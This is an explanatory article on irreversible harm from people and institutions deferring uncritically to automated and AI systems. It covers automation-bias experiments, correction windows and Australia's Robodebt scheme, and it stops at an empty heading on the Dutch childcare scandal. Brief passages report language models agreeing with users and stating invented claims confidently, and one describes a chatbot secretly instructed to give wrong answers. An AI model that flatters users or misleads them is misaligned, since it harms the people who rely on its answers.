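# Irreversible harm from uncritical deference to AI systems

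## What is uncritical deference, and when is a harm irreversible?

Uncritical deference to an AI system means acting on its output without weighing available evidence that could have shown the output to be wrong. Officials do it when they stop a payment because software has flagged a claim, and private users do it when they follow a chatbot's advice about a medicine without reading the leaflet. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied this habit for more than thirty years, much of that time with systems far simpler than today's. People often discover these errors, and those affected often recover what they lost, but some losses remain after the error is corrected.

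Suppose a benefits office runs a program that compares the income claimants declare with the wages employers report. The program matches people only by name and date of birth, and it attaches another woman's wages to a claimant's file. A caseworker sees the fraud flag and stops the payments the same afternoon, without opening a letter from the claimant's real employer that would have settled the matter and was two clicks away. In the third month, the landlord evicts the claimant for unpaid rent. In the sixth, the office finds the mistake, apologises and pays her everything it withheld, with interest, but by then another family lives in the flat.

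### Deference, trust, overreliance and automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, define epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. They think deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task that people cannot check, or that would take them unreasonably long to check. The problem in the benefits office was that the caseworker deferred uncritically, skipping a check that would have taken little effort.

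*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust, a state of mind, as a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on good expectations of what another will do. It uses "overreliance" for the behavior of accepting a wrong output, or handing over a decision, beyond what the system's capabilities warrant. Trust often leads to overreliance, but people also rely on systems they do not much trust, to save time or to avoid blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not regard tools such as COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as particularly reliable. They preferred to use them anyway because doing so reduced the professional risk of their own decisions, so lowering their trust in the software would change little.

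Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, over contrary evidence. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on a false instruction commits an error of commission. A pilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift, commits an error of omission. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contrary evidence as part of the concept, so a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias only if the instruments visibly contradict it. The EU's AI Act uses the term more loosely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the Act's rule on human oversight as it stood in July 2026, describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output. That wording doesn't mention contrary evidence and makes automation bias nearly the same as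 overreliance.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose that contrary evidence is available to a person if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with their best effort, recognise it as contradicting the output. Evidence does not qualify if workload or bad design means the operator would need unreasonable effort to reach it. The employer's letter clearly counts as available. If the office had given its caseworker forty seconds per file, the letter might not count, and then her error would not be automation bias. The office would still have acted on the flag without weighing a letter it held, so an institution can defer uncritically even when none of its staff show automation bias.

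### Weak and strong automation bias

In the example, the caseworker never opened the letter. Suppose instead that she had read it, noticed that the figures conflicted, and stopped the payments anyway because she assumed the program had information she lacked. Jovchevski and colleagues call the failure to consult contrary evidence *weak* automation bias, and following the cue despite knowing of that evidence *strong* automation bias. They treat the weak form as a kind of negligence. The strong form is deference in the strict sense, because the person has seen the evidence and trusted the machine over it. Putting the letter on the caseworker's first screen might therefore cure the weak form, but it would not help with the strong one.

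Experimental evidence supports each form. For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite Lyell and colleagues (2017), who had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no software advice. The experimenters attributed the errors of commission partly to students looking up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

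Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own view for a conflicting AI recommendation. Switching improved accuracy in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it did make them worse.

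A sceptic can reply that these experts were not biased. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for the experts' confidence, and someone unsure of her own reading may sensibly prefer a system that has worked well for her. Jovchevski and colleagues answer first that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's actual performance, regardless of the user's confidence in her own ability, and that outcomes are the way to test this. That seems too quick, because a person who follows an excellent system when it makes a rare error also gets a bad outcome, and nobody would call her biased. Their second answer is better. They imagine a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, then defers to a high-risk score even though he knows the system's data underrepresent such applicants. His low confidence does not excuse him,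 because he had a specific reason to distrust this score.

There is also direct evidence that people sometimes set aside their own firm judgment. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had participants play a trust game with strangers and told some of them that an AI had recommended cooperating. Among players who had already judged their partner very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated with the AI's advice. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. We can't infer much from a laboratory game about how large the effect would be in a benefits office, but the result makes it hard to argue that strong automation bias never occurs.

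### Who defers, and who bears the loss

Sometimes a person follows AI advice about their own life, as when a patient asks a chatbot whether a symptom can wait. They bear any loss themselves, so they have good reason to check the advice, though they may lack the knowledge to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues note that much of this advice concerns relationships, careers or moral choices, where there is no agreed standard for showing that someone relied on it too much.

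When an official or professional follows an output about someone else, that other person usually bears the harm if the output is wrong. The caseworker lost nothing when the flag proved false. The claimant knew where she worked and could have identified the error in seconds, but she had no part in the decision.

Software can also issue a decision with no person involved. In that case the institution deferred earlier, when it chose to let the software's outputs take effect unchecked, and that choice covers every case the software handles. Whether or not an official signs the decision, the party that defers is not the one that bears the harm. Ordinary caution works tolerably well when people run their own risks, but it protects much less when the risk falls on someone else.

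### Four kinds of harm

The claimant got her money back but not her flat. An *irreversible harm* is a loss that later correction cannot undo, even if somebody pays compensation. Some harms can be undone whenever the decision is corrected, but many can be undone only if it is corrected in time. The *correction window* is the period during which correcting a decision still restores what the person would otherwise lose.

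| Kind of harm | What correction achieves | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | Restores the earlier position whenever it comes | A wrongly collected debt, refunded with interest |
| Reversible within a correction window | Restores the earlier position only if it comes in time | A stopped rent payment before the eviction |
| Compensable but not restorable | Cannot return the thing, but money or a substitute makes up for it | A lost flat, for a tenant content with a similar one |
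| Neither | Cannot return the thing, and no payment makes up for it | A death |

Real cases can be hard to place in a single row. A refunded debt belongs in the top row only if the person could spare the money until it was returned. If a household went without heating or borrowed at high interest to pay a false debt, the refund does not cover those losses. The loss of a home can move through three rows in a few months. Correcting the error before the eviction prevents the loss, and an equivalent flat may make up for it afterwards, but perhaps nothing can make up for it if the person had nursed a parent there or has a child who must now change schools.

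Some harms can be reversed only within a period that no authority can extend, and missed rehabilitation is the clearest example. If a patient's recovery depends on therapy in the weeks after an injury, an insurer that wrongly refuses it can reverse its decision six months later and pay for the same sessions, but they may not produce the same result. Unlike an eviction, which a court can suspend, the body's healing can't be paused. When a wrong decision would lead to a death, it can be corrected only before the person dies. Money paid to the family may matter a great deal to them, but it compensates them for their own loss and restores nothing to the person who died.

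Whether a harm is reversible often depends as much on the speed of correction as on the decision itself. Let *W* be the length of the correction window, *D* the time until someone notices the error, and *C* the time from noticing it to putting things right. The loss can be reversed only if *D* + *C* is shorter than *W*. In the benefits case, *W* was under three months and *D* + *C* was six. If noticing the error took most of that time, even an instant remedy afterwards would have come too late. Uncritical deference causes harm by lengthening *D*, which a caseworker who opens the letter can reduce to minutes.

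The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for automated decision systems under a federal directive. It assigns each project one of four impact levels, based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. An earlier version described decisions of little impact as "reversible and brief" and those of very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

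The current scoring gives reversibility little weight. The impact questions together supply at most 52 of the 169 risk points, or 31%. A project that scored the maximum on impact and zero elsewhere would be rated Level II, "moderate impact". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department unsure whether a harm is reversible scores it as though the risk were low.

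### The objection that everything is irreversible

One might object that the sorting rests on a confusion, because nothing that happens can be undone. Even the refunded debtor has lost the months she spent worrying. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) accepts that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time is linear. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon, for example, can never spend that afternoon working. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it.

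He concludes that irreversibility comes in degrees and matters only when the loss is worth caring about. The useful question is usually how much it would take to reverse the harm, which can range from a trivial amount to a prohibitive or infinite one. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm more serious but leaves a trivial one trivial. The distinction between the four kinds of harm still holds despite the objection if we treat them as regions on two scales: the value of what the person loses and how much it would take to get it back. The debtor can't recover the months she spent in anxiety, and that loss matters, but it doesn't put her in the same position as someone who has lost her home.

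The bottom row of the table depends on more than cost. Sunstein borrows from environmental ethics the idea that some goods differ in kind from money and have no real substitute. People still make trade-offs about such goods. Parents take some precautions for their children and not others, but would think it bizarre to infer that a child equals a sum of money. So a court that awards damages for a death has not shown that the death was compensable in the sense of the third row. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies the same analysis to public health and medicine, which are closer to the cases that matter here than forests are. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) adds that a loss is irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when what can be done is not enough. Outsiders may never know whether it is enough, so an official who classes a lost home as compensable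 is guessing whether compensation is enough for the person who lost it.

Sunstein's analysis is also a reason not to assume that caution is safe, since acting and waiting can both lead to irreversible losses. If a hospital delays its response to a correct alarm to get a second opinion, the patient may die. How much to give up for time to check is a separate problem.

### Irreversibility for a whole society

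A society can suffer a lasting loss even when no single person does. Suppose the benefits office finds after ten years that its program was wrong throughout. To decide the cases again, it needs people who can read an income file, records of what claimants submitted, and another way to process cases. If the experienced caseworkers have left, the program saved only its scores, and no rival supplier or manual procedure survives, the office still can't do without the program after discovering the error.

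Some of these losses last longer than others. An agency can train new staff in a few years if anyone remains to teach them, but nobody can reconstruct evidence that the agency threw away. Institutions may also keep a system they could in principle drop. Sunstein draws on a judicial opinion in which Stephen Breyer observed that administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly finished building project than one they have only begun. The opinion concerned construction, but an office may well be similarly reluctant to drop software it has built its routines around.

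The broadest concern is the loss of skills. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast the narrow loss of mental arithmetic to calculators with a broad loss of reasoning, writing and judgment to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The narrow loss is tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is well defined and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models lack that reliability across the tasks people give them, and that the skills at risk are the ones people would need to notice a mistake. This argument is about what heavy use could lead to, and its premise about reliability will weaken as the models improve.

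### What cases of simple automation can show

Several of the best-documented disasters of deference involved software that used fixed rules and data matching, not machine learning. They still count as evidence about AI because the behaviour in question is human. A caseworker usually cannot tell whether a neural network or a few lines of arithmetic produced a fraud flag, and can ignore a letter in the file that contradicts it just as easily either way. The experiments also support this, since medical students followed faulty prescribing software and pathologists followed an AI system's estimate. The harm that follows an error, such as an eviction or a missed therapy, is the same whichever kind of software made it.

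The inference is weaker where the output itself has changed. A fraud flag is a single claim that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that a language model produces fluent prose that may be partly right, presents invented claims in the same confident tone as facts, and tends to agree with the user. Each of these could make people check less than they would with a flag. A language model's errors may also be harder to trace. A fixed rule tends to fail in the same way for everyone, so investigating one case well can expose thousands of others, whereas a language model's errors may vary from one user to the next. Other differences could reduce the risk, since users can ask a chatbot for its sources, which they can't do with a fraud flag, and a more accurate system will more often deserve deference.

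Incident reports help a little in comparing older systems with modern ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and counted an entry as overreliance only when all three agreed. These cases made up a sustained share of reported incidents from 2015 to 2025, a period that began well before chatbots were common. Reports include only failures that someone noticed and wrote down, so they cannot show how often people overrely on either kind of system. Older cases are therefore more useful for understanding how an institution treats a system's output, and what harm errors in that output cause, than for estimating how often a modern system will mislead its users.

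## Why do people and institutions defer, and when are they right to?

Checking an output always takes time but helps only when the output is wrong. Let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* the value of the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile when *e* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. People often misjudge these quantities, and their employers can change them. For example, a caseworker who bears none of the loss may act as though *L* were close to zero.

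### How people stop checking

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a review of automation complacency in health care, observe that people generally avoid mental effort and adopt any shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may accept a language model's answer without checking it when a task demands more attention than they have.

Eye movements give some idea of how deferring to AI saves effort. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which an AI system wrongly suggested that some mammograms showed no cancer. Readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time, which suggests that some missed cancers because they had stopped searching.

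People also learn to stop checking a system that is mostly reliable. If 2% of fraud flags are wrong, a caseworker who opens every file finds no error in 49 out of 50. If she skips the check on a wrong flag, nothing happens to her, because the error surfaces months later and someone else has to deal with it. Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and conclude that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

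The habit of deferring can form quickly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites research in which drivers began to misuse driver-assistance systems after only a few encounters. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the system and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

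People also tend to take a language model's polish as a sign of competence, because its citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing resemble expert writing. A person usually needs knowledge to write that way, so these features are some evidence of competence in human writing. But a language model can produce them just as easily when its answer is wrong, so a reader who relies on them will underestimate *e*. Similarly, users have little reason to recheck an answer that matches what they already believed.

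### What the experiments found

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of this design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button for each of 100 events. Half had a simple automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others.

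Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one. On average they thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated trust can't explain these errors. The aid also did not obviously free their attention for other work, since their tracking was no better than the other group's and they reported just as much effort.

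In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists with different amounts of experience read mammograms alongside AI suggestions of a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. Even the most experienced radiologists were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with radiologists reading without AI, so the study does not show whether radiologists would have done better with no suggestions.

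Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

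Blinded assessors gave physicians who received flawed advice an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received unaltered advice 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. This trial also had no group working without AI.

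In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from handing over a defined task, as people do with a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a quick answer that is tempting but wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

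Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those in the first experiment scored 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised their confidence, even after errors. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid for each correct answer and gave feedback after every question. The payments and feedback changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice still made them less accurate.

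Participants could have worked out many of these puzzles from the wording alone, so the evidence against the chatbot's wrong answers was already on the screen. Following those answers fits uncritical deference better than reasonable reliance. Doing better with good advice and worse with bad advice would not be enough to show this, because the same is true of anyone who takes advice, including a patient who sensibly follows her doctor.

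*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The experimenters chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used nearly always did. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

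Financial incentives helped only partly. When participants stood to gain or lose ten cents on each answer, and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, compared with 41% for those without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen unrequested, and people still rarely declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but that seems too strong. Whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person knows, and the participants could hardly have known that the experimenters had picked questions the model would fail. Many had probably received good answers from chatbots before. People may extend the trust they built up on ordinary questions to kinds of questions on which they have never tested the system.

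### How institutions make agreement the easy choice

An organisation can make deference sensible for its staff even when it is bad for the people they decide about. Suppose a caseworker must close 30 files in an eight-hour day, which gives her 16 minutes for each. Agreeing with the software takes one click, but disagreeing requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes, longer than she has for a whole file. Her managers may have written the rule to prevent careless overrides, but it discourages careful ones just as much. She also has to write the justification after she has checked the file, so even if she has read the employer's letter and believes it, she may still let the flag stand.

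Fear of blame can also lead her to agree with the system. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that a fraud flag is wrong. If she overrides it and the claimant turns out to have cheated, the file will show that she went against the system. If she agrees and the flag is false, she has followed the procedure and can blame the software, its supplier or the manager who bought it. Agreeing is therefore safer for her even though she thinks the flag is probably wrong. The Canadian judges and lawyers who valued risk scores for reducing their professional risk were responding to a similar incentive.

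Telling staff they are accountable may not stop them from deferring uncritically to AI. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation created opportunities for error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, however, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But this finding came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

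Janhonen and colleagues describe hospital tools that are sold as "decision support", but whose recommendations clinicians may adopt with little or no assessment because they are under pressure to be productive. They argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, the tool has in practice replaced the clinician's decision.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how this might happen in a welfare office, using the case of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality decide whether people qualify for benefits. Avola is a rule engine rather than a machine-learning system. It applies welfare law that programmers have turned into explicit rules and legal experts have validated. According to the city's public register of algorithms, caseworkers always have the final say.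 A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make these decisions. They might be short of time, or have to give quality-assurance staff a written justification whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation.

De Troya and colleagues then mapped how a loss could occur, using a safety analysis method also used in aviation and energy. In their scenario, a government database holds outdated information about a claimant, so Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker sees a tool that simply "implements the law" and assumes it is free of the biases that affect data-driven systems. She approves the result, and the claimant loses benefits she is entitled to.

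The study mapped this scenario but did not measure how often caseworkers disagree with Avola or whether having to justify a disagreement deters them. Its eight participants came from the municipality's algorithm governance and product staff, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups, and none was a frontline caseworker. Still, the scenario suggests why people might defer even more to a simple rule engine than to machine learning, since someone who knows that the rules are right may forget that the facts could be wrong.

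Organisations can influence how much their operators defer to automated systems. Kahn and colleagues describe the US Army's approach to its Patriot missile system as biased towards the system, and the US Navy's approach to its AEGIS combat system as biased towards the human. They attribute such differences to choices about procedures, doctrine, training and certification, though a comparison of two services can't show which of these choices mattered most. Their AEGIS case also includes an incident in which bias *against* the automation caused harm, so favouring human judgment also carries risk.

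### The case for deferring

The experiments exaggerate how often deference goes wrong, because the experimenters made the advice fail far more often than a good system would. In Skitka's experiment, the aid worked on 88 of the 100 events and failed on 12. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. Removing the aid would have prevented automation bias but increased the total number of errors.

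Evidence from medicine is similar. Janhonen and colleagues worry about complacency, but they cite a meta-analysis of over 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the process of care and patients' outcomes. They also cite a 2023 randomised study in which AI made clinicians more accurate and efficient overall, although nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with misleading AI output. When interviewed, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, which suggests that a system can help people on balance while causing errors they don't notice.

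A bolder argument is that human judgment sometimes makes a good system's results worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians who used a language model did significantly worse at diagnostic reasoning than the model alone. One proposed explanation is that they lacked skill in prompting it. They may also have dismissed good suggestions. The study used written cases, however, which favour the model because they leave out anything a physician would learn by examining a real patient.

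Overriding a system can do harm when the system is more accurate than the person overriding it. Suppose that a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a caseworker in 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the system will be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. If the caseworker always defers, she will be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. Her disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to override the system, however strong it is, unless she tends to be more confident when she is right.

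Ibrahim and colleagues describe the opposite of overreliance, in which people ignore accurate recommendations because they overestimate their own ability or have seen the system make a mistake. This can also cause irreversible harm. If a radiologist dismisses a correct warning of a tumour, the cancer may have spread too far to cure by the next screening.

This case for deferring is strong, but it usually rests on counting all errors as equally harmful. In Skitka's experiment, the aid's advantage would disappear if the errors it caused were on average about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. In a benefits office, the difference could easily be larger. An office that misses a fraud loses money it may later recover, but a claimant who is wrongly flagged can lose her home. A fraud-detection system can therefore make fewer errors than the staff it replaces and still do more irreversible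 harm.

### What makes deference warranted

In the calculation above, the odds were 18 to 8 in favour of the system whenever the caseworker disagreed with it. Suppose she now opens the file and finds the letter from the claimant's real employer. If such a letter is 20 times more likely to be there when the flag is false than when it is true, the odds become 18 to 160, and the chance that the system is right falls to about 10%. She should now override it. The letter changed the odds because it was *independent evidence*, meaning information that the software had not used. She would have learned almost nothing from rereading the same score or the same mistaken wage record. Deference is uncritical when such evidence is available and nobody considers it.

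The calculation also depends on the 90% figure, which must come from *known reliability on cases of this kind*. A program may match salaried employees to their wages almost perfectly but often fail on people with three part-time jobs, so its overall accuracy would mislead a caseworker who mostly handles the second group. Some offices have no figure at all. The municipality's impact assessment for Avola includes a question about which error measures it used, and the answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". Avola may well be excellent, but a caseworker can't tell from that answer how far to trust it.

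People seem to make some use of reliability information when they have it. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the two signals only together, so the improvement may have come mostly from the ratings of individual recommendations.

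Even a good estimate of reliability goes out of date when the system or the people it assesses change, so deference is warranted only if people also get *feedback when the system is wrong*. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy that the software misread an image, but a benefits caseworker may never learn of a mistake, because a claimant who loses her payments may move away or give up without appealing. If no errors are reported, the caseworker cannot tell a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

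## What happened when governments acted on automated accusations of fraud and debt?

In Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, authorities demanded money from people on benefits without adequate evidence that they owed it. Software selected or decided many of the cases, and each government took years to correct its mistakes. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands put much of the blame on bad law, harsh policy and officials who already knew of the problem.

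### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits fortnightly, in amounts that depend on what the person earned that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared recipients' declared income with tax records and demanded repayment where the two seemed to conflict. The software used arithmetic and fixed rules, not machine learning. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

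Tax records showed only the total an employer had paid someone over a stated period, which could be a whole financial year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half, and truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. If her employer reports that she was employed for the whole year, the software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

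The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income, the woman is entitled to the full A$500, but an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce that to A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. If the employer had given her exact dates of employment, the same software would have assigned all her earnings to the first half of the year and found no debt.

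Averaging is accurate only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, which was rare among people on benefits. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, an unemployment payment, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. During that year about 500,000 people joined and 325,000 left. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford adds in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. People who took such work were therefore especially likely to have uneven earnings, for which averaging gave wrong results.

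### How recipients came to bear the burden of proof

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its files with tax records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Officers chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, looked through each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to give more detailed pay information. Under Robodebt, the department treated a discrepancy as sufficient evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

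Many people could not do so. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

Other recipients never learned that they had to respond. The department wrote to the addresses on its files, but many former recipients had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected most cases to end in averaging by default. Others logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, without any warning that the department would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

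The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, so someone who knew exactly when she had lost her job might not know that she needed to prove the date. The Royal Commission concluded that some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to show that they did not owe it.

The department then recovered the money by reducing people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds or sending debt collectors. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that people took out loans, sold their cars or used up savings to pay. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes how Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could then no longer afford medical care for her daughter, who was unwell, and a later refund couldn't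 provide that care when it was needed.

### Who knew, and when

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. A policy adviser warned that it might produce incorrect debts. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. But by early March, a version of the proposal intended for Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.

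This omission was at least partly deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet submission.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the national body for welfare charities had written to the minister explaining the averaging error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns.

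The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics from then on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official, Serena Wilson, had also engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the commission could not be used in a criminal trial.

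Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised. The government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging that November, shortly before the Federal Court made a declaration against the practice.

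The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### The deaths

According to The New Daily (2023), Rhys Cauzzo took his own life in January 2017, about ten weeks after debt collectors began pursuing him for roughly A$17,000. They had sent him six letters and called him 13 times. The government later reduced the debt to zero.

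Two mothers testified to the Royal Commission about the role of Robodebt in their sons' suicides. The Commission also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters, and it was confident that there had been others, but nobody knows how many. *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* (McCutchan) examines the social media claim that the scheme killed 2,030 people. That is how many people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving one of 925,000 letters about their income. The department did not record how they died, and in any group that large many people will die of unrelated causes.

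Officials did not need to know the total number of deaths, which is uncertain, to see that something was wrong. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the deaths may have led to reviews of particular cases but did not prompt either department to substantively review the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

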